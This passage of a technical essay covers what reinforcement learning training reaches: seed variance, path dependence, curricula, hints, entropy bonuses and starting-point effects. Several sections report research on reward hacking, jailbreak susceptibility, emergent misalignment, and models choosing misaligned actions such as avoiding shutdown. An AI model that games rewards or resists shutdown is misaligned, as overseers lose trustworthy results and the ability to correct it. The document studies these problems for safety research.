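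Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has no regret and a λ of 30:

| Episodes | F of the simple policy | F of the complex policy | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 112 | 186 | Simple |
| 1,000 | 169 | 207 | Simple |
| 2,000 | 276 | 228 | Complex |

The preference changes from the simple policy to the complex one at about 1,460 episodes. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F, and by 2,000 episodes the complex policy is about e^48 times as probable as the simple one. The theory therefore predicts jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

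Elliott and colleagues looked for such jumps in ordinary gradient training, using an agent that had to find cheese in a small grid world. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes, and in the others it was equally likely to be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability, then to head for the top left region by a fixed route that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply.

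The estimate of λ detected these changes even on a subset of situations where the policies had the same regret, so it might reveal that a model has changed how it solves a task even when its reward has not changed. But the evidence comes from a small grid world, and the theorem concerns Bayesian learning. Elliott and colleagues say its relationship to gradient descent remains an open question, so the match between prediction and experiment does not show that the free energy formula governs training.

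### Where the accounts disagree

The two accounts make different predictions when the starting model favours the more complex of two equally rewarded policies. If closeness decides, the complex policy keeps its lead. According to the free energy formula, the simple policy should win by a factor of roughly

n^(difference in λ)

With 10,000 episodes and a difference of 2, the odds are a hundred million to one. A prior preference for some weights changes F only by a constant, so with enough data the starting point should hardly matter.

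They also differ on whether the order of training matters. A Bayesian learner ends with the same beliefs whatever order it sees the data in. Brown and Young's agents did not always end with the same preferences when the stages were swapped, which is some evidence that the starting policy plays a role. However, the effect was small overall, and agents trained in different orders did not see the same data, because each agent's behaviour determined what it saw.

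Neither the year-label experiment nor the grid world settles the question. Refusing questions after 2025 and refusing them after 2026 are probably about equally complex, so the free energy formula doesn't clearly favour either. In the grid world, the later policies earned more reward, so reward alone could explain why the agent moved on to them.

A direct test would use two starting models that can each follow either a simple or a complex policy for equal reward. One model would initially tend towards the simple policy and the other towards the complex one. If long training leads both models to the simple policy, complexity decides the outcome. If each model keeps the policy it started with, the starting policy decides it, at least for runs of that length. The models would have to be tested on problems where the two policies act differently, because both policies earn the same reward in training.

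## Allowing for chance

Two runs can share a starting model, reward, method and budget and still end with different behaviour. The randomness comes from four main sources:

- **Initial weights.** These are random in pretraining, and later stages often add a small new part, such as an adapter, that also starts with random numbers.
- **Data order.** Each run shuffles its examples or problems differently.
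- **Sampled attempts.** In reinforcement learning, the policy draws its own attempts at random.
- **Hardware arithmetic.** Processors round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics processors do not always keep to one order.

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so reusing it repeats the first three but does not control the fourth.

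### How reinforcement learning amplifies luck

The effects of early luck can grow in reinforcement learning because early successes change what the policy samples next, whereas an unlucky shuffle in supervised training changes only the order of the examples.

Geodesic simulated this with two equally rewarded actions that start out equally likely and a third that earns less. With exact gradients, the two good actions stay equally likely. With sampled attempts, one of them comes up more often by chance in the first few steps, which makes it more likely to come up again. Runs from the same start ended with very different mixtures of the two. The mixtures varied less with a larger batch and a lower learning rate, but Geodesic changed both at once.

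A short calculation separates the two effects. Let η be the step size, B the number of attempts per step and s the success rate. While the two good actions are level, sampling adds this much variance to the logarithm of their ratio at each step:

variance per step ≈ η² × s(1 − s)² / B

The number of steps a run needs is proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size, so the variance over the whole run is proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. Halving the step size or doubling the batch size therefore halves that variance, and either change doubles the number of attempts the run uses.

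The rich-get-richer effect then widens any gap that sampling has opened. If the good actions start near 3% each and one is 2% more common than the other, it is about 20% more common by the time the success rate reaches 98%. Combining the two effects gives these approximate results for runs that start level at 3% each:

| Attempts per step | Step size | Attempts in the run | Split between the good actions that a third of runs exceed |
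|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 33,000 | 58 to 42 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 8,300 | 65 to 35 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 8,300 | 65 to 35 |

### Small changes early and late in training

Supervised training is also sensitive to small changes, mostly at the very beginning. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical image classifiers, slightly changing the weights of one and removing all other randomness. Changing a single weight at the start left a high loss barrier between the finished networks. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barrier, which suggests the networks had learned different functions.

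The sensitivity fell sharply within the first 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only a very large change, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier. Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate and wider, shallower networks made training steadier, but even combining them did not remove the early sensitivity.

Pretrained models were usually far steadier, but more pretraining did not always make them steadier. On two of five language tasks, copies of BERT fine-tuned from the last pretraining checkpoint had higher barriers between them than copies fine-tuned from much earlier checkpoints.

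Some reinforcement learning policies remain fragile late in training. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied 1,000 different single updates to each of 600 policies for controlling a simulated robot. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how often this happened. In the failures examined closely, the robot usually moved normally until one misstep made it fall or get stuck.

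A final checkpoint can therefore score badly because of its last update. Testing several checkpoints from the end of a run shows whether a low score is typical of the run. Rahn and colleagues also found regions of low return on straight lines between policies from different runs, but almost none between policies from the same run. They suggest that each run may specialise in one family of behaviours.

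### How much language models vary between seeds

Training runs with different random seeds can become less alike even as their loss falls. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models with 14 to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. Predictions from different seeds became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the final predictions differed more between seeds than those of the untrained models had.

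Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found lasting differences in safety behaviour. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The researchers used models with a billion weights, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each, and gave every one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks, and correlated these rates between models:

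| What two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the individual pretraining run than on the data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates remained the most effective in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

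Reusing the seed barely made the models' weaknesses more alike. On one dataset, their correlation was 0.814 across different seeds and only 0.844 across repeated runs with the same seed. Tiny differences in hardware arithmetic were apparently enough to produce a largely different pattern of weaknesses. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed the same kind of gap between shared and separate pretraining runs.

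Fine-tuning results can vary just as visibly with the seed, though the seed can change some behaviours much more than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three runs that differed only in their seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. The lowest-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

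Some reinforcement learning results vary much less from run to run. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning on code with three seeds gave standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports two runs of the same recipe that differed by at most 2.1 points on all benchmarks except one, where they differed by 4.0.

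These scores average over many problems, so they could hide differences like those between the jailbreak results. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a more specific measure, how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning, and tested two rewards with three seeds each. The results varied between seeds. With a reward for accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With a reward for faithful reasoning, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The accuracy reward produced both the lowest value and the joint highest, so a single run of each could have put either reward ahead.

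### The debate over path dependence

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger opened a debate among AI safety researchers about how sensitive a model's generalisation is to such details. They call this sensitivity path dependence.

If training is highly path-dependent, what a model learns first can remove the pressure to learn an alternative. Checks partway through training are then informative about the finished model, and early interventions can have lasting effects. But two laboratories that follow nearly the same training procedure might produce models with different goals.

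If path dependence is low, most runs converge on the same solution, perhaps because later learning replaces early habits. Researchers could then predict the result from general properties such as simplicity, as the free energy formula does, without following each training step. But a model's good behaviour halfway through training would be weak evidence of how it will behave at the end.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger analysed both cases separately because researchers knew so little about which solutions training favours.

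There is evidence for each side. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found much the same large-scale internal structure in a small language model trained from four different seeds, and the larger models studied by Fehlauer and colleagues became more similar again after diverging. The jailbreak results support the other side, as do the BERT models of Juneja and colleagues, only some of which learned the word-matching shortcut.

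The answer also depends on which property we are predicting. In the jailbreak study, the choice of data explained about 49% of the variation in how often a model failed overall, and the pretraining run explained 32%. But the run mattered far more in determining which prompts the model failed on. So it is more useful to ask how path-dependent a particular behaviour is under a particular method than to look for one answer for all training. We should expect more path dependence when a policy generates its own training data and several behaviours earn similar rewards, because early chance differences can then compound.

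### How many runs to make

The number of runs needed depends on whether the result is a score that varies smoothly or a behaviour that a run either learns or does not. For scores, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two recipes, at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs 11 runs per recipe and one of 3.2 points needs 40. With a σ of 1 point, as in the smaller code models, a 2-point difference needs six. These numbers are rough when σ itself comes from only a few runs. Three seeds gave Kirouane and Petrocheilos a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

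When runs either succeed or fail, their average can be far from every individual result, which makes it a poor guide to the next run. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a small model to choose the right software function for a request, partly by having it imitate a larger model. One version of the method averaged 57.1% accuracy over three seeds. Two of the runs averaged about 85%, and the third scored 0.9% because it nearly always stopped writing before it named a function.

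Researchers should therefore report the share of successful runs separately from the score of those runs, since the two can move in different directions. On a counting task in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, average accuracy over all runs fell as model size increased across some ranges, because the larger models succeeded less often, even though the average over successful runs kept rising.

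Suppose the question is whether a recipe reaches a behaviour in 10% or 50% of runs. A simple rule is to decide on 50% if at least a certain number of runs succeed:

| Runs | Successes needed to decide on 50% | Chance of error if the rate is 10% | Chance of error if the rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 5% |
| 13 | 4 | 3% | 5% |

Thirteen is the smallest number of runs that keeps both errors below 5%. Doing the runs one at a time often gives an answer sooner. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of a 10% success rate by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each success multiplies the odds in favour of a 50% rate by five. If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, two successes in the first two runs favour 50% by 25 to 1, and five straight failures favour 10% by about 19 to 1.

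Researchers need to decide what counts as success before they see the results, and to give each run a new seed for every source of randomness they want to allow for. For example, if they fine-tune one pretrained model ten times, they can't tell from those runs how much a second pretraining run would differ.

Telling a 10% success rate from a 50% one is also easier than ruling a behaviour out. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with any success rate up to 26%.

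### Several short runs or one long one

If each run has a chance q of reaching the behaviour, the chance that at least one of n independent runs does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 20%, ten runs give an 89% chance. But on a fixed budget, ten runs must each be a tenth as long, which usually lowers q. If one long run succeeds with probability Q, n shorter runs that share its budget are better only when each succeeds with probability above

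1 − (1 − Q)^(1/n)

If one long run has a 50% chance of success, two half-length runs have the same chance of producing at least one success when each has a 29% chance. This break-even chance per run falls to 16% for four quarter-length runs and 8% for eight runs of one-eighth the length.

Whether several short runs do better than one long run depends on when success happens. If a run is equally likely to succeed at every stage, splitting the budget makes no difference. If success becomes more likely the longer a run has trained, one long run is better, as it was in the puzzle runs. The long run's advantage is largest on a plateau. Halfway through the wait for a 1-in-1,000 answer to become common, its probability has only doubled to 1 in 500, so two half-length runs achieve almost nothing.

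Restarts are better when runs commit early and seldom change afterwards, as most did in the bricklayer simulation.

Suppose 30% of runs settle on the desired behaviour during the first tenth of training, and the rest never do. One full run has a 30% chance of success. Five pilot runs, each a tenth of the full length, use half the budget and have an 83% chance of producing at least one with the desired behaviour. Spending the other half on continuing that pilot gives it 60% of the training in a full run. The plan works only if that is enough training and an early test can identify the right pilot. In Geodesic's example of faithful work and reward hacking, an early test would have favoured faithful work, although the hack took over much later.

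Choosing the best of several runs by test score also favours runs that were lucky on that test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) used two test sets to measure how reliably image classifiers withstand small changes to their inputs. For models that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.966. For models trained on a set of Mars images, it fell as low as 0.311, so a seed that looked best on one test set could be ordinary on the other. The chosen run therefore needs a fresh test, which gives a better estimate of how it will behave than the score used to choose it.

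## Choosing a different starting point

Changing the starting model can change the odds that a run learns a behaviour, whereas repeating the run only gives another chance at the same odds. By the count from the puzzle experiments, a run of 10,000 groups of 8 has about a 90% chance of learning a behaviour that the starting model shows in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. The chance falls to about 7% if the model shows it in 1 of every 10,000.

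Developers can raise the starting rate during pretraining, in a shorter mid-training stage on selected data, or with demonstrations. They can also change the problems during the run, so that each phase begins from a stronger model than the last.

### Headroom and the edge of competence

A better start helps only if the run then works on suitable problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models (100 million weights) whose whole training history they controlled. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations needed. The models first trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An attempt counted as right only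 if every step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the starting model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. On longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. There were no gains when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

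Zhang and colleagues call the productive range of problems the model's "edge of competence". These are problems the model usually fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves. Much easier or harder problems mostly provide no training signal, because every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The researchers suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities. Some of those studies used standard maths and code, which pretraining covers well, while others used unfamiliar synthetic tasks. The explanation is plausible, but their evidence comes from tiny models that had seen only one kind of problem.

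### Pretraining data

Pretraining can make a difficult behaviour reachable without including examples of it, provided it teaches the parts. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the same arithmetic in two kinds of story, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every level of difficulty.

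When the rarer setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in that setting. At 1%, it improved even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The threshold for this model therefore lies between 0.1% and 1%. It could be quite different in a larger and more varied corpus, where 1% may also be a very large amount of text.

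In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works. They trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality maths, and started reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a grade-school maths test from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of training on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning.

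Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, depending on the seed. Bansal and colleagues left these failures out of their main results, so these show how much a successful run gains but not how likely a run is to succeed.

Competition maths was harder to learn this way, and relevant pretraining data helped more than model size. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning to pretraining made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. A model four times the size, trained on the original data, started with higher accuracy but gained no more.

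Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, turned the relationship into a formula. They pretrained chess models on human games, gave them demonstrations of possible lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

pass@1 after training = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

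Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives higher scores to models with lower pretraining loss. The slope g is the improvement from each tenfold increase in C, and it grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens. At a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the final score was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it was strongest for the longest training.

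Pretraining and reinforcement learning share a compute budget. In the best runs of the 20-million-weight chess model, reinforcement learning's share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-weight language model trained on maths, but the formula applies only before scores level off.

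### Mid-training

Mid-training can raise the rate of a behaviour without repeating all of pretraining. It also takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one reinforcement learning problem with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each uses as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens.

They divided a fixed budget between the two stages, using problems with 11 to 14 operations in both. Allocating 20% to reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on new problems from that range, but 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On these harder problems, using both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

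The choice of data may matter more during mid-training than during reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) reports that including science data in mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a graduate-level science test during later reinforcement learning. Varied data can also help. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models first trained on their own solutions to problems, which they wrote using several approaches. Reinforcement learning then produced more answers that combined approaches, although the mid-training data did not explicitly demonstrate such combinations.

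A model with a higher success rate just before reinforcement learning can still do worse afterwards. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, compared two ways of using the same 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles. The usual method put them in a separate stage after pretraining. The alternative mixed them into the last part of pretraining and, in most runs, into reinforcement learning as well. The separate stage gave higher accuracy on the standard puzzles before reinforcement learning, but the best mixed runs were more accurate after it.

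The separate stage also weakened some of the model's general abilities, while mixing preserved them almost completely. In another experiment, Song and colleagues mixed general mid-training data into reinforcement learning on maths. The resulting models were worse at coding than a model trained in separate stages, but overtook it after all of them received the same coding training. A small test run of reinforcement learning from each candidate may therefore be a better way to choose a starting model than comparing their initial scores.

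### Demonstrations

Demonstrations can introduce a behaviour that the model almost never shows, because their training signal stays strong when the behaviour is rare. How well this works depends on how many solutions the model sees per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used one solution per problem, direct reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@1 than demonstration training. With about 23 solutions per problem, demonstration training alone had the highest pass@8 and pass@32 of the methods compared.

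Both kinds of demonstration training lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, whereas reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging an update from demonstrations with one from reinforcement learning at every step. Among methods that used one solution per problem, this had the highest pass@32 and kept the model's general abilities, but its pass@1 was lower.

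Training on demonstrations can make a model worse when they differ from its own reasoning. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 maths problems that a model with 4 billion weights had failed in all 128 attempts. After training on full written solutions, the model's pass@1 on these problems was 2.0%, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2025, a competition outside the training set, fell from 48% to 34%.

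Qu and colleagues found no good stopping point for this training. After many passes through the solutions, the model had memorised them, and its outputs varied too little for it to explore. When training stopped early, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. They also tried a gentler version, which kept only the opening of each written solution and let the model complete it. Reinforcement learning on the resulting model solved virtually no more hard problems than ordinary reinforcement learning.

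The content of demonstrations also affects how a model reasons after reinforcement learning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a language model to play chess, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Demonstrations of the best move led to the strongest play, but the model's written reasoning often did not match the move it chose. Demonstrations that continued for several moves led to comparable play, reasoning that matched the move, and more stable training.

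### A curriculum that moves with the model

The edge of competence moves as the model improves, so problems that suit the start of a run can become too easy. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing during training which problems lie at the edge.

The curriculum of Cai and colleagues also helps the model with problems beyond that edge. In each of three rounds, they first sorted the problems as described earlier, which takes up to 768 attempts per problem. They then chose ten problems the model rarely solved and ten it had not solved, fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to these twenty, and ran GRPO on a wider selection.

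Across five models and three maths tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had left 538 test problems unsolved, counting each model's failures separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

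For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning had a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three tests. That model's starting scores look suspiciously low. It solved none of the AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt, while the smaller and newer Qwen model used by Qu and colleagues scored 48% with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. A short token limit or a strict answer format may have hidden some of Qwen3-8B's ability, in which case part of the improvement came from learning to finish or format its answers.

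Adding easier problems can slow progress on hard ones. When Qu and colleagues added 256 easy problems to their 256 hard ones, pass@1 on the hard set fell from 13.6% to 8.2%. With about 1,000 easy problems, it fell to 2.2%. They attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the answers that already earn rewards. The hard problems may also have received a smaller share of the attempts. In a test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a closely related easy problem did.

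### Hints and partial solutions

A hint raises the success rate on a hard problem without requiring the model to imitate a whole solution. Qu and colleagues gave the model the shortest opening of a written solution from which it could succeed at least once, and told it to continue. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard problems in training came with these hints. Only the model's own continuation received a training signal.

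This resembles starting some attempts at the second decision in the earlier two-step example. The model first learns what to do from a promising position, which makes reaching that position worthwhile. Qu and colleagues then tested the trained models without hints:

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
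| Hard problems, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same, with hints added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The training set included the hard problems, so the HMMT competition is the better test of whether the skill extends to new problems. The first row also shows why a problem can still be learnable after 128 failed attempts. In a fresh test, 0.6% of the starting model's attempts succeeded, which was enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to make progress.

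Whether a model keeps an ability without hints depends partly on how it uses the hints. Qu and colleagues changed the instructions to forbid repeating or referring to the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. Their explanation is that by going back over the hinted steps, a model learns to succeed from positions it could reach on its own.

Other methods try to limit dependence on hints. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a hint only when all the rewards in a group of trials are equal, and varies how much the hint reveals. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints and penalises hints that produce successes unlikely to carry over to the problem without a hint.

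Hints can still narrow what the model learns. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with versions that supplied pseudocode or the main idea, once each had learned the training problems about equally well. The hinted versions learned these problems faster and did about as well on close variants, but transferred less to distant ones. This seems to conflict with the HMMT results above, possibly because hints help most on problems that would otherwise provide almost no signal, and somewhat reduce transfer when the model could have learned the problems without them.

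### Making an unwanted behaviour rarer

The same tools can lower the starting rate of a behaviour that developers do not want training to reach. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Geodesic's researchers pretrained versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on different text about AI. They then asked each version to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown.

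| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each scenario in the first column, so those results partly measure how well the model learned the right answers. The second column is better evidence of a wider change.

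Much of the difference remained after the models were trained on demonstrations and on preferences between answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining also worked well. Without that prompt, the model given the documents only at the end chose the misaligned action 15% of the time after all training, compared with 13% for the model given them throughout.

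The researchers did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. OpenAI later used 230,000 of the same documents, about 340 million tokens, and included reinforcement learning, but little of the effect remained in situations far from those in the documents. The original researchers' questions also listed the misaligned action as an option, so they do not measure how often a model would come up with it while attempting a task, which is the rate that matters for reinforcement learning.

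### Delay and prevention

Lowering the starting rate can protect a desired behaviour permanently if the unwanted one earns the same reward, because the more common of the two extends its lead. If the unwanted behaviour earns more, a low start usually only delays it. The hacking example from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how long the delay can be. Faithful work starts at 5% and earns 0.8 on average, while the hack always earns 1:

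| Hack's starting rate | Time until the hack overtakes faithful work, ordinary gradient | Same, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 732 | 8 |
| 0.5% | about 4,300 | 12 |
| 0.1% | about 147,000 | 20 |

The two columns measure time on different scales, so only the changes within each column are comparable. With the ordinary gradient, making the hack ten times rarer delays it about 200-fold. A hack that starts at 0.1% first falls to about 0.004% as faithful work takes over. On any realistic budget, this delay could be mistaken for preventing the hack.

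The protection is fragile because it depends on the update rule and on faithful work earning a reward. Under the natural gradient, the same tenfold reduction makes the wait only about two and a half times as long. On a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, only the hack earns a reward, and a hack that starts at 0.1% reaches one half in 506 units. In a language model with shared weights, a hack learned on such problems could spread to solvable ones, so removing impossible or broken tasks may protect as much as changing the starting model.

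*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes training two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Both reliably learned to hack, and they also hacked tasks with a different structure. They showed almost no other misbehaviour in tests without a clear or guessable reward.

### Correcting the reward instead

If the hack earns less than faithful work, longer training no longer favours it. Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding sound reasoning as well as right answers:

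reward = α × (1 for a right answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (score for correct steps)

The researchers also tested a stricter rule that rewarded a right answer only if every step was correct. Rewards that took the steps into account raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced errors in the structure of the reasoning. They could check the steps because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step, which is rarely true of real tasks.

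IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that exploited loopholes in their training environment even when the reward function was correctly designed. Correcting the reward therefore means checking the whole task for exploits, including its files, tools and tests, and checking again as the model becomes more capable.

A starting model that rarely hacks makes exploits harder to find. If the model uses an exploit in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, a test of 200 attempts will miss it 98% of the time. Developers could look for exploits with a model that hacks readily, fix the ones it finds, and then train from the model that rarely hacks.

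### Side effects of narrowing the start

Removing text about a behaviour also removes information about why people object to it. A reader made this point about reward hacking in the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*. Filtering out every mention would probably make hacking rarer at first, but a model that came across it anyway would have less information to help it interpret what it had done. In the paper's experiment, adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did.

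How a model interprets reward hacking can affect the rest of its behaviour. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes causes much broader misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment, and alignment pretraining did not prevent this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a more specific remedy, training a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this belief and maintained it under adversarial questioning, but learning to hack still made it more broadly misaligned. Stating the same idea in the prompts during reinforcement learning worked much better, keeping misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack.

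Changing the starting point can also reduce useful abilities. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. With the documents present throughout pretraining, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding them late kept science accuracy at 83%, but the score on a general knowledge test fell from 53% to 47%. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

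## Changing how training searches

Training may reach more behaviours from the same starting model if the model makes more varied attempts or learns more from its rare successes. Most methods for this change the reward or the update rule. Others search over behaviours or weights without following the reward gradient at the current policy.

### Entropy bonuses

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. An entropy bonus of strength α makes training maximise J + αH instead of the average reward J. In the one-situation softmax policy, the push on an action becomes

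pᵢ × [(rᵢ − J) + α(ln(1/pᵢ) − H)]

The added term is positive for rare actions and negative for common ones. In the earlier three-action example, a bonus of α = 0.1 cuts the push on the mediocre, common action A from 0.036 to 0.013 and raises the push on the excellent, rare action C from 0.005 to 0.010. It also weakens the push against action B, which earns nothing, from −0.041 to −0.023. The bonus helps rare actions whether or not they are good, and its effect on C still shrinks as C becomes less probable.

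This can be enough in small worlds, as in the grid where an entropy bonus removed the failures. But a language model chooses each token from about 150,000, so useless alternatives far outnumber useful ones. With a bonus of weight α, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). If one action earns 1, the rest earn nothing and α = 0.1, the right action gets 99.99% of the probability when there are four actions, but only 13% when there are 150,000.

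The bonus does more harm in longer answers. If it adds a 0.1% chance per token of derailing the reasoning, it leaves the reasoning intact in 97% of 32-token answers, 60% of 512-token answers, and about 1 in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. *TRE* (2026) found this pattern on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value. A bonus of 0.0001 helped when answers were limited to 32 tokens, but not when the limit was 512.

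The strength of entropy regularization is also hard to set. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made a maths model's entropy explode, while 0.001 did not. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relationship between entropy and performance varies greatly between tasks, so high entropy is not a good target in itself.

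### Why token noise rarely finds a new plan

Sampling at a higher temperature and rewarding entropy both add randomness to each token separately. A new strategy may need many unusual choices that fit together. If it needs ten and each has a 10% chance, independent noise produces the whole strategy on average once in 10 billion attempts.

Noise that stays fixed for a whole attempt can shift all ten choices together. Suppose one in a thousand random changes to the weights raises the chance of the right choice to 80% at each step. The new strategy then appears about once in 9,300 attempts. This comparison understates how well token noise works when the model has already learned the strategy, because one unusual opening sentence can then make the remaining steps likely.

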